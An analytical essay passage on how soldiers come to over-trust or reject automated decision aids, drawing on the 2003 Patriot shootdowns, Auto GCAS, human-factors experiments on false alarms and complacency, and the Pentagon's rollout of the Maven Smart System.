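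Hawley also found a culture of "unwarranted trust in automation". Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests before the war, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or cover it in training. Crews still believed that the software would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The test results made that trust unwarranted, though it was less unreasonable given what the Army had told the crews.

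An Army board of inquiry also criticised the training for rote drills, which taught crews to carry out a procedure quickly but not to judge whether it fitted the situation. The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and after 1991 it had cut the amount of training crews received. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), another cause was that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

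Hawley and Vane had both formed a view before the study began. Hawley had been warning about automatic mode since 1992, and Vane had already complained of "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned the study. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions, and later evidence supports those conclusions. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, which the Army had written partly to prevent further shootdowns, crews made many of the same errors, and simulated friendly fire was still common.

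### Why a poorly trained crew makes a system fully automatic

Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Suppose Patriot is in semi-automatic mode and recommends firing at 11 tracks, nine of them missiles and two of them aircraft. An operator who cannot tell when the software is likely to be wrong has no grounds for refusing any particular track, so she approves all 11. Automatic mode would have fired at the same 11 slightly sooner. Requiring her approval therefore does not protect the two aircraft, even if she is conscientious.

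If the same operator refused two of the 11 tracks at random, she would have only a one in 55 chance of picking both aircraft, and she would let a missile through more often. Telling an untrained operator to be more sceptical could therefore make matters worse.

Better training would not always be enough. An expert in the battery that shot down the Tornado would still have had no IFF reply and no link to the wider air picture, although she might have known that anti-radiation missiles were an unlikely threat and waited a few seconds longer. Hawley has come to doubt that any training can prepare people to supervise a nearly autonomous system reliably. Patriot's automatic mode also gives even skilled operators few chances to influence an engagement.

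### From too much trust to too little

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, forbade Patriot crews to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that permission, and he thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done.

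Within a few weeks, the military went from trusting Patriot too much to barely using it, although the software had not changed. The crews' opinion of Patriot hardly mattered, because commanders decided how far crews could rely on it.

The Army later found less drastic remedies. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement and avoids the drawbacks of putting launchers on standby. Crews also began to practise on cases like those of 2003 and to question the software's classifications. According to Brookings, later Army doctrine permitted only manual engagement of aircraft, while crews still typically engaged ballistic missiles in automatic mode. This division is sensible, but it depends on the software classifying tracks correctly. In 2003 the software put both false tracks in missile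 categories, so a rule for aircraft would not have applied to either.

### An automatic system that pilots learned to trust

F-16 pilots have come to trust the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control of the aircraft from them. The US Air Force began fielding it on F-16s in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a trainee over Arizona who had passed out during a hard turn.

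Pilots had some reason to be wary, because older ground warnings had often sounded when there was no danger. An unnecessary pull-up would be worse than an unnecessary alarm, especially in combat or close formation, so engineers designed Auto GCAS to act only at the last moment, after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2016) examined test pilots' reactions. Their trust depended partly on the absence of unnecessary pull-ups, on a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what they would have flown themselves, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability.

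Ho and colleagues interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). The pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but kept some healthy scepticism. A recorded save is unusually good evidence for a user, since it shows that the system worked when a pilot would otherwise have died. However, interviews can't separate how much of the trust came from the saves and how much from the low number of nuisance activations, and they measure attitudes more directly than behaviour.

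Because Auto GCAS acts late, it may fail to prevent some crashes that an earlier pull-up would have avoided. The engineers could accept this because a pilot whom the system fails to save is usually no worse off than without it. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles made the opposite tradeoff, catching more possible threats but also producing more false alarms. Auto GCAS also requires much less of its user. The pilot does not have to judge a recommendation within seconds, and can benefit from the system even while unconscious.

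### The same technology under different rules

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, which can also identify threats and fire without human input. The Army's doctrine favoured automatic operation, whereas the Navy had several sailors help identify each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction. Doctrine and training can thus lead people to rely on similar technology in different ways. But the comparison cannot isolate their effect, because a warship also has a larger crew and a different job from a Patriot battery. The Navy's approach did not prevent the crew of the USS *Vincennes* from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. According to the analysis that Kahn and colleagues cite, Aegis correctly showed a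 civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Following the system's data more closely would have saved the airliner. The 1991 manual came out after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the Navy trained the *Vincennes* crew.

### Why the rejected systems are a poor sample

The Patriot crews of 2003 relied on their screens, which someone who had studied only DCGS-A and ALIS might not have expected. Troops rejected those two systems, and both are well documented because users complained, auditors investigated and, in the case of DCGS-A, a rival company went to court. There is little reason to write a report about an aid that soldiers use sensibly for 20 years.

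Investigating some kinds of cases more often than others can greatly distort a forecast. Suppose an army fields 100 decision aids. Troops reject 20 of them, trust 10 too much and trust the other 70 about as much as they should. Investigators examine 15 of the rejected aids, 5 of the overtrusted ones and 2 of the rest. Rejections make up 15 of the 22 documented cases, or 68 per cent, although troops rejected only 20 per cent of the aids.

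Patriot shows that troops can trust a system too much as well as too little, but adding it does not make the sample representative, because investigators studied it only after it had killed people. Nobody has a list of every aid the US military has issued and how troops treated each one, so the true rate of rejection is unknown. DCGS-A and ALIS are evidence of how soldiers respond to software that fails week after week, but they reveal little about how soldiers treat a system that appears to work, as Patriot did for 12 years before it shot down the Tornado.

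## What makes an operator ignore an aid or stop checking it?

Analysts who used DCGS-A saw it fail week after week, while Patriot crews believed their system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. Human-factors researchers have found that such distrust and trust depend heavily on which errors people see and how much effort checking takes.

### False alarms and rare targets

Even if a detector is very accurate, most of its alerts can still be wrong when targets are rare. For example, a detector might flag 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly flag 5 per cent of everything else. If 1 per cent of objects are targets, only about 15 per cent of its alerts are right, but if 30 per cent are targets, about 89 per cent are right. The table shows the counts for 10,000 objects.

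| | 1% are targets | 30% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 3,000 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 2,700 |
| False alerts | 495 | 350 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 15% | 89% |
| Targets missed | 10 | 300 |
| Share of unflagged objects that are targets | 0.1% | 4.3% |

More generally, let $p$ be the share of objects that are targets (the base rate), $h$ the share of targets that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of other objects that it flags. The probability that an alert is right is then

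$$q = \frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}.$$

An alert from this detector multiplies the odds that an object is a target by $h/f$, which is 18. Where only 1 per cent of objects are targets, an alert raises the odds from 0.01 to 0.18, which means 0.18 correct alerts for each false one. Where 30 per cent are targets, it raises them from 0.43 to 7.7.

Whether to act on an alert also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $C_w$ be the cost of acting on a false alert and $C_m$ the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting costs $(1-q)C_w$ on average and ignoring costs $qC_m$, so an operator who has to choose between them should act when

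$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_w}{C_m}.$$

If acting on a false alert is as bad as ignoring a real one, an operator should follow a detector's alerts where targets are common but ignore alerts from the same detector where targets are rare.

Either answer can reverse when one kind of error is much worse than the other. If striking a wrong target is ten times as bad as passing up a right one, nobody should strike on an alert alone even where 89 per cent of alerts are right, because the odds that an alert is right are 7.7 to 1 and would need to be at least 10 to 1. If letting a missile through is 100 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, a crew should fire even though 85 per cent of alerts are false, provided that nothing friendly is in the sky. These calculations assume that the detector works equally well in both settings, which is often untrue when an army moves it from a desert to a city.

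An operator rarely knows the base rate, so she has to judge the detector by the alerts she gets. If 1 per cent of objects are targets, there is almost a one in five chance that her first ten alerts will all be false, and she may well conclude that the detector is broken. Researchers call the resulting neglect of alarms the "cry wolf" effect. F-16 pilots had similar reasons to be wary of their older ground warnings. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect, but that remedy requires a trustworthy alarm and would do little for an operator whose alerts are right only 15 per cent of the time.

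Ignoring the alerts altogether would still be disuse if she has time to check them. The detector flags 585 of the 10,000 objects, including 90 of the 100 targets, so she could find 90 per cent of the targets by examining about 6 per cent of the objects. An aid whose alerts are usually wrong is useless for deciding what to hit, but it can still be very useful for choosing which objects to examine.

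People do not always judge an aid by how often it is right. In an experiment by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, participants seemed to pay attention only to how often the alarm went off. An operator who took frequent alarms as a sign of a bad aid would wrongly doubt this detector where targets are common, because it flags about 31 per cent of objects there and about 6 per cent where targets are rare. But Zuniga and colleagues suggest that their result came from a simple reward structure and from the lack of any explicit downside to trusting the automation. Soldiers would usually face such a downside.

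### Alerts and silence

An operator can trust an aid's alerts without trusting that all is well when there is no alert. Joachim Meyer, who studies responses to warnings, calls acting on alerts "compliance" and relaxing when there is no alert "reliance", a narrower sense of the word than usual. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance.

Suppose a drone operator has software that flags vehicles while she flies the aircraft and talks on the radio. If it often flags rocks, she will be slow to respond to its alerts, and may finish her radio call first. If it often misses trucks, she will respond quickly to each alert but keep scanning the video herself between alerts, which takes attention from her flying. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found roughly this pattern in 2006 in a simulation of unmanned aircraft control.

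The two effects are not fully independent. In a later experiment with Jason McCarley, Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms reduced operators' trust in both the aid's alarms and its silence, while misses seemed to reduce only trust in its silence. False alarms also hurt overall performance more than misses did. A plausible reason is that operators can't easily overlook a false alarm but may never find out about a miss.

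The base rate also affects how far an operator can trust the absence of an alert. In the table, an unflagged object has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a target where targets are rare and a 4.3 per cent chance where they are common. An operator who moves to the area where targets are common should therefore trust an alert more and the absence of one less. An operator who thinks only about whether the aid is "reliable" will probably trust both more or both less.

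This distinction also fits the F-35 maintainers. They refused alerts when they overruled ALIS's false signals to ground an aircraft. They also tracked inspection deadlines themselves rather than assume that no inspection was due when ALIS gave no alert.

Soldiers may not notice how an aid's errors affect their own work. Monfort, a psychologist who worked with the US Army's night-vision directorate, studied augmented reality, which overlays computer markings on what a soldier sees. The type of error the system made strongly affected how well participants performed, but it had less effect on how much they said they trusted the system. A designer who used soldiers' trust ratings to choose between a system that gives too many alerts and one that gives too few could easily choose the worse one.

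### Why people abandon a reliable aid

People often expect too much of an aid before they have used it. Dzindolet and colleagues told some participants they would see a program's verdict on each of 200 slides of Fort Sill, and told others they would see a previous participant's. The researchers warned both groups that the aid was imperfect, but participants still expected the program to make only about 14 errors on average, compared with 46 for the human. Guessing at random would produce about 100.

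An aid can easily disappoint such high expectations. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) likewise reports that an automated system's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did.

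A strong reaction to failure can be reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks that a new aid is either good, with an error rate of 5 per cent, or poor, with an error rate of 25 per cent. An error is five times as likely from the poor aid, but a success is only about 1.27 times as likely from the good one, so it takes seven successes to make up for one error. This reasoning can't justify the choice made by 81 per cent of participants in the earlier studies, who preferred their own answers to those of a program they knew was far better.

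In a similar study by Moes and colleagues, which the Army Research Laboratory report describes, 67 per cent of college students also ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

Distrust only partly explains why operators ignore an aid. In one of the experiments, 23 per cent of participants said they chose their own answers because they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others thought it was fairer to earn a reward by their own efforts. About 17 per cent of those with an automated aid gave a moral reason like this, compared with 44 per cent of those who thought their aid was another person. An officer who feels personally responsible for a strike might have a similar reason to decide for herself, and showing her better accuracy figures would not remove it. But the participants were students playing for cafeteria coupons worth 50 cents per correct answer, so their reasons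 are weak evidence of how officers think.

Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people compare how good they think the aid is with how good they think they are. Since people tend to overestimate their own ability, they may reject an aid even when they rate it fairly accurately. Feedback on performance could correct the comparison, and disuse fell when researchers told participants how much better the aid was doing, either after each slide or at the end. Explaining why the aid makes mistakes could also help correct it.

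The 2003 studies tested the effect of explaining why an aid might err. The program searched pictures for contrasts that suggested a human being, so it could, for example, mistake a dark bush for a person. Participants who received this explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when its performance did not justify doing so.

The result shows a risk in explaining an aid's faults. Ideally, an officer who learns that a detector makes mistakes in shadow would reject its alerts there and accept them elsewhere, which would reduce what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. But she may instead find the mistakes more forgivable and accept more alerts of every kind. That would help her if she had been rejecting a good aid, but make her worse off if the aid was bad. An army that explains its software's errors should therefore test whether soldiers get better at identifying wrong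 recommendations, because they could come to trust the software more without improving at this.

Telling people how accurate an aid is seems to affect their reliance on it much less than letting them see its errors. In the experiment where participants saw the verdict before answering, Dzindolet and colleagues randomly assigned them to a program that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. Half the slides contained a soldier, so the 60 per cent program was only slightly better than guessing. Participants knew their program's accuracy and had unlimited time to answer after the slide disappeared, but they did not rely more on the better programs. The researchers thought this might be because they had given the accuracy figure early and had not followed it with regular feedback.

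### Why people stop checking

Researchers call the failure to monitor an automated system closely enough "complacency". The Army Research Laboratory report describes a 1993 flight simulation in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it. Participants did two tasks by hand while automation handled a third, system monitoring. The automation was right 87.5 per cent of the time for some participants and 56.25 per cent for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

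Participants relied too much on the automation when its accuracy was constant, whether it was high or low, even though at the low level it was wrong almost half the time. When its accuracy varied, they monitored it properly. In a related study, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman suggested that the fluctuations lowered people's trust and so kept them watching. The results suggest that people became complacent less because the automation was accurate than because nothing changed to prompt them to look again.

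Workload also mattered, as participants who had only the automated task to watch did not rely on it too much. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. If they are right, telling a busy officer to be vigilant will do little unless someone reduces her other work.

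But operators can stop checking an aid without a heavy workload. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies of errors that people made with automated help. It found automation bias among people doing a single task, typically when they had to diagnose a problem and the aid's answer was hard to verify. This fits the Patriot crews, who had little to do for most of a shift but, in the Tornado case, had almost no way to check the symbol on the screen.

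Lyell and Coiera conclude that the common factor is cognitive load, which can come from one hard decision or several easy tasks. Their evidence is patchy because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. An experiment on prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, also counts against a simple link with load. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong, but more complex tasks and interruptions did not make either mistake more common.

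Busy people may also stop learning how good an aid is. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which participants classified vessels, suggests that operators under pressure may rely on an earlier judgment of an aid's reliability instead of tracking its current performance. The participants had only one task, so the study did not test this. If the suggestion is right, an officer who formed a good opinion of an aid during a quiet month could keep that opinion through a busy one, even if the aid was making more mistakes on unfamiliar targets.

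Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and costs $k$. For an operator who would otherwise follow the recommendation, the check is worth making when

$$k < (1-q)C_w,$$

that is, when it costs less than the average loss from following the aid unread. Consider a supply officer whose software recommends truck routes. A wrong route wastes ten hours and a check takes 20 minutes. If the software is right 89 per cent of the time, following it unread wastes about 66 minutes per recommendation, so she should check. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, the average loss is 12 minutes and she should stop.

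The same calculation gives a different result for an air strike, because killing the wrong people is so harmful that a 20-minute check is worthwhile even when the aid is right 98 per cent of the time. But the work feels much the same in both jobs, and 49 of every 50 checks find nothing wrong. The officer has to do all 50, while someone else suffers if she skips the one that mattered. Repeatedly finding nothing gives her reason to stop checking, and she may never see a mistake that shows why she should continue.

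A run of correct answers may make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from what they believed was an AI. After that, even very experienced radiologists rated only 46 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 per cent when it was right. All the radiologists saw the same opening run, so the experiment cannot show how much the run contributed.

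Habit can produce either disuse or misuse, depending on whether people start in manual or automatic mode. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated orange juice plant for two hours a day over three days and could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control. They rarely switched during a session, even after a subsystem failed. Dzindolet and colleagues add that the effort of switching can keep people in the mode they began with. The choice of default is therefore important, because a crew that starts in automatic mode, as Army guidance recommended for Patriot by 2002, may stay there when it should not, and an analyst who starts with a spreadsheet may never move to a better program.

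Danger does not always keep soldiers from relying too much on automation. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted in 2001 that disuse would be the greater problem in combat, and that misuse might not exist at all among people with so much at stake. They cited interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned off their automated systems. Two years later, Patriot crews misused automation in combat. The researchers had assumed that people who care about the result will make the effort to decide for themselves, but effort is of little use without time or independent information. High stakes can also make following the aid seem safer, as they did for a crew who thought a missile was coming straight at them.

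### How a better aid can turn disuse into misuse

Suppose the detector in the table gave false alarms on 0.1 per cent of non-targets instead of 5 per cent, and still caught 90 per cent of targets. Where 1 per cent of objects are targets, it would raise about 100 alerts per 10,000 objects instead of 585, and 90 of the 100 would be correct.

An analyst who ignored the old detector because most of its alerts were false may start accepting every alert from the new one. Her character and training are the same, and she is responding to a real improvement. But if a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a missed target, acting on the ten false alerts does as much harm as missing 100 targets, while acting on the 90 true ones prevents only 90 misses. She would do slightly better to ignore the detector than to accept every alert unchecked, and much better to check each one. At ten minutes per alert, checking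 would take about 17 hours, down from about 98 with the old detector, but she is no longer inclined to do it.

She may also stop searching for targets that the detector does not flag. It still misses ten in every 100. When she distrusted it, she searched the images herself and probably found some of those ten. If she now treats the absence of a flag as proof that there is no target, she will miss those too.

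Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people over-rely more on a more reliable aid. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, two sets of experiments found that they did, but neither their own study of the 60, 75 and 90 per cent programs nor the 1993 flight simulation found such a difference. This may be because an improvement changes behaviour only when people notice it, or when it makes the aid seem better than they are. Raising an aid's accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent may leave a confident analyst as dismissive as before, while a further rise to 90 per cent may persuade her to trust it completely.

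In a 1985 analysis cited in the Army Research Laboratory report, Robert Sorkin and David Woods found that the alarm threshold that worked best for an automated monitor alone did not work best for the monitor and its operator together. Developers who compare two versions of an aid without users may therefore field the one that works worse with them.

Relying more on an aid can still be worthwhile even if it increases misuse. If a wrong action and a missed target were equally bad, the analyst who accepted all 100 alerts would do better than if she ignored them, because she would make ten mistakes instead of missing 90 targets. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors even though people followed some of the wrong ones. The study recommends helping clinicians verify the software's advice, but reports that earlier attempts had little success.

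## How widely and how willingly has Maven been taken up?

Maven grew out of an object detector that was wrong more often than right. In December 2017 American special operators in Somalia received software that marked people and vehicles in drone video, found it useless and disconnected it. By July 2026 every unit in the US Marine Corps had to file its operational reports through Maven. The Marines are mostly filling in forms rather than using the kind of detector the special operators rejected, so Maven's wider use does not necessarily show that soldiers have learned to trust AI.

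### What people do in Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, beginning with drone video. The Maven Smart System, a platform that grew out of the project, puts data from many sources on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. Before the platform existed, analysts moved between unconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says that staff spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. He probably did not measure this, but the figures suggest why a shared map could attract people with no interest in AI.

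For targeting, computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images or drone video, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. A user can then pick a target, compare the aircraft that could strike it, order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Users also rely on large language models to answer questions about documents and search for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this, but the Pentagon told its suppliers in 2026 to remove it after a dispute over how the military could use it.

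| Function | What the user does | Does it need machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared map | Looks up friendly forces, sensor feeds and reports | Mostly not |
| Object detection | Confirms or rejects boxes on images and video | Yes |
| Choosing a weapon | Compares options by distance, fuel and time to strike | Not necessarily, since written rules could rank them |
| Unit reporting | Enters data that feeds a commander's dashboard | Very little, since people supply the data |
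| Text tools | Asks questions about documents or detections | Yes |
| Sharing with allies | Checks what disclosure policy allows | Partly, for searching the policies |

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract to extend Maven from a small group of testers to thousands of users at five commands. One example the company gave reporters of the program's value was a map showing commanders where their own troops were (Defense News, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). Staff have since begun using Maven for modelling and simulation as well (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The number of Maven users therefore can't show how many rely on AI recommendations, or even see them.

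### The operators who unplugged it

The Somalia story comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, retells much of its history. The Pentagon had promised to field AI by the end of 2017, and the project's team met the deadline. But the software, in Manson's words, "may as well have been in a closet", because the special operators disconnected it.

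A contractor from the project then helped the operators, who gradually found that the models could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of the detections were still wrong. The operators' opinion of the software seems to have improved more than the software did, perhaps because the contractor showed them which jobs it could do.

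Disconnecting the detector was probably reasonable at first. The operators already had people watching the video, and each wrong box distracted them. The detector did find the person in the bushes, which suggests it was still useful for deciding where to look. But one find in one raid is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many other people it missed.

Kraus suggests that some of Manson's sources may have given her a curated view of the project, which is a good reason to be careful with its success stories. The account of the unplugging is more credible, because people who wanted to make Maven look good would be unlikely to invent it.

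By 2018 Maven's algorithms had reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, though many potential users remained reluctant. The detections then usually appeared inside the program a unit already used to watch drone video. A unit could switch off the AI and lose nothing else, so its choice was good evidence of what it thought of the AI. Maven is now a platform that also holds the map and the reports, so a unit's decision to use it is weaker evidence of its opinion of the AI.

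### How accurate the detector was

Published accuracy figures for Maven range from below 10 per cent to about 60 per cent. The lowest figures are for the first generation of models in unfamiliar terrain. They come from Manson's book, as reported in an Intercept article that Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises. The Intercept does not link them to Somalia. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Defense Department data for the highest figure.

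| Date | Conditions or task | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2017 | Early use in Somalia | Fewer than half of detections correct |
| First generation of models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30 per cent, at times below 10 per cent |
| Published March 2026 | Identifying objects | Roughly 60 per cent |

The models have very likely improved since 2017, but these figures are poor evidence of how much, because they may not measure the same thing. Suppose a detector scans an area containing 100 trucks and marks 60 of them as trucks, along with 90 rocks. It has found 60 per cent of the trucks, but 60 per cent of its marks are wrong. Both "60 per cent accurate" and "wrong more than half the time" would be fair descriptions of this detector.

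Maven's performance also depends heavily on conditions. Its developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so Somalia should have been one of the easier places to use them. Camouflage makes targets harder to detect. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of his targets because the rest are camouflaged. His software is not Maven, but camouflage would probably make Maven less effective too.

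An officer deciding whether to accept a yellow box needs to know how often such boxes are right for that kind of target, in that terrain and weather. An overall figure of 60 per cent could mislead her badly about both tanks in the desert and trucks in a forest if the detector is right 90 per cent of the time about the first and 30 per cent of the time about the second.

### How the 18th Airborne Corps took it up

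The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. Its staff and the software companies involved developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how they did it and discussed her findings in Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* (2024).

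Probasco attributes much of the success to "trilingual" leaders, who understood the technology, military operations and procurement rules. They knew how much flexibility the contracting system allowed, and they used a network where new companies could test their software without first getting onto the Defense Department's main network. In Somalia, the contractor had helped American operators get some value from existing software, but the corps had the advantage of being able to influence how the software developed.

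This explanation is plausible, but Probasco studied a successful case. Other units may have had equally capable leaders and made no progress with similar software, in which case "trilingual" leaders would be less important than they seem.

CSIS quotes an assessment that the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the American cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The comparison may be generous, since the corps was in an exercise and the earlier cell was at war, but the saving in staff is still very large. The comparison doesn't show how many of the targets were correct, and the saving is no evidence for CSIS's statement that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". If 20 people handle as many targets as 2,000 did, each person handles a hundred times as many. They can check each target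 as carefully as before only if the earlier staff spent nearly all their time collecting data, as Cukor's 97 per cent would suggest.

Maven's first big test in war came in Ukraine. After Russia's invasion in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to send the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism for possible targets. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The busiest day averaged one every five and a half minutes, but each target may have had much longer because several analysts could work at once. The locations were slightly imprecise, so the Ukrainians presumably had to do some checking themselves before they fired.

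One officer in Manson's book describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is rare evidence of how readily users accept the system's suggestions, as distinct from how widely the system is used. The officer may have been approving suggestions without checking them, or may have checked them quickly, since an expert can recognise a tank in an open field in a second. To judge the officer's speed, one would need to know how hard the images were and how many of the algorithm's wrong identifications the officer rejected.

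### How many people use it now

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir, its supplier, claims that the number has doubled every six months for over two years. CSIS extrapolates from this claim to about 80,000 users in 2026. At the same rate, Maven would have as many users as America has active-duty troops, roughly 1.3 million, by the middle of 2028. It is also unclear whether "users" means people who work in Maven every day or anyone who has ever opened an account.

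The Marine Corps has given a more useful number. Some 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August 2026, Daniel Terrill reports in Military Times. That is about 3 per cent of the active-duty Marine Corps, but most Marines do not work in a headquarters and have little reason to open Maven. It would be better to compare the 5,500 with the number of Marines whose jobs involve planning, intelligence or reporting.

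Access has since grown much faster than people could learn the software. The Marines' earlier licence covered selected commands and worked only on the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has allowed every command, including the reserves, to use Maven on any network where its staff have authorised access. The effect on monthly use will be more informative than the number of new accounts.

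Other reports suggest that uptake is patchy. *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence that Maven had moved beyond "fragmented deployments". Asked in August whether all the combatant commands could use Maven's latest technology, a Pentagon official did not answer directly. An April 2025 GAO report, cited by CSIS, found that the Pentagon had yet to specify and track concrete goals for its wider effort to connect its forces' data. Maven is now central to that effort. The Pentagon therefore had no agreed definition of success to compare the user numbers with.

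Training has struggled to keep up with the fielding of Maven. In March 2026 Army instructors were still developing a standard eight-hour course for Maven operators (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The head of the training plan said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it needed to deliver training as quickly as possible. The Army's staff college also planned to teach Maven to mid-career officers.

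Eight hours is a tenth of the basic training that DCGS-A required. The shorter training may reflect better software, since learning to use a map shouldn't take two weeks. But a day is very little time to learn when a detector is likely to be wrong, which takes practice with both wrong and right detections. Six weeks, the time in which I Corps officers say they introduced Maven, is also short for this. A headquarters can move its work into a new program in six weeks, but its staff will have seen the detector in only one season.

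### The officers who prefer PowerPoint

NATO acquired its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025. Everyone in Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, can now use it, though some don't want to. In November 2026 Colonel Arnel David, the American officer in charge of introducing it, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* about a "frozen middle" of officers. He said the generals and admirals understood the need for such tools, but his own peers preferred to "stick with the PowerPoint".

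David sees these officers every day and probably describes them accurately, but he gives no figures, and persuading them is his job. His explanation is also incomplete. Generals mostly look at the finished picture, whereas staff officers have to enter the data, change how they work and take the blame if the briefing fails. A colonel whose commander still expects slides may have to do the work twice if he adopts Maven. His preference for PowerPoint is disuse only if his headquarters would plan better without it, and David's complaint does not show whether it would.

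The operators in Somalia rejected an AI detector after trying it, but an officer who sticks with PowerPoint may never have seen an AI detection and may have no opinion about computer vision. Improving the models would do little to win him over, while a commander who asked for briefings in Maven might win him over within a week.

Soldiers who disliked DCGS-A, the system the Army had issued, used to choose Palantir's software instead. Cukor, who helped bring the software to Afghanistan in 2011, says it was "immediately a hit" and had 250 users within eight weeks. Most of that use was voluntary. Palantir now supplies the official system, and the unofficial alternative is presentation software.

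### What uptake means when people have no choice

Since 7 July 2026, Marine units have had to report their operations and activities through ODIN, an application inside Maven. Previously, Marines wrote situation reports as documents, which staff at each level compiled and passed on. Now they enter individual data items, which the software assembles into a dashboard for commanders. According to Marine Corps Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026), commanders also had to activate their Maven licences and ensure that key staff did the same.

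The 5,500 Marines who used Maven in the month before the August summit probably include many who opened it because of this order. An officer who thinks Maven is worthless has to open it as often as one who loves it. In the headquarters of 200 officers imagined earlier, an order like this would raise uptake from 20 per cent to 100 per cent without changing anybody's mind. It might also lower the share of AI recommendations that users accept, because the users would now include the 160 sceptics.

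Such an order makes sense because a shared dashboard is of little use if half the units are missing from it. Each unit's reports also mostly benefit others, so units would probably file too few if reporting were optional. But a commander used to a complete picture may assume that nothing is happening where the dashboard is blank, when a unit has merely failed to report.

An order to use Maven doesn't rule out workarounds either. A staff could keep writing its report in Word and have a corporal copy the figures into Maven just before the deadline, and the usage log would look perfect. Similarly, F-35 maintainers worked in ALIS every day but tracked inspection deadlines elsewhere.

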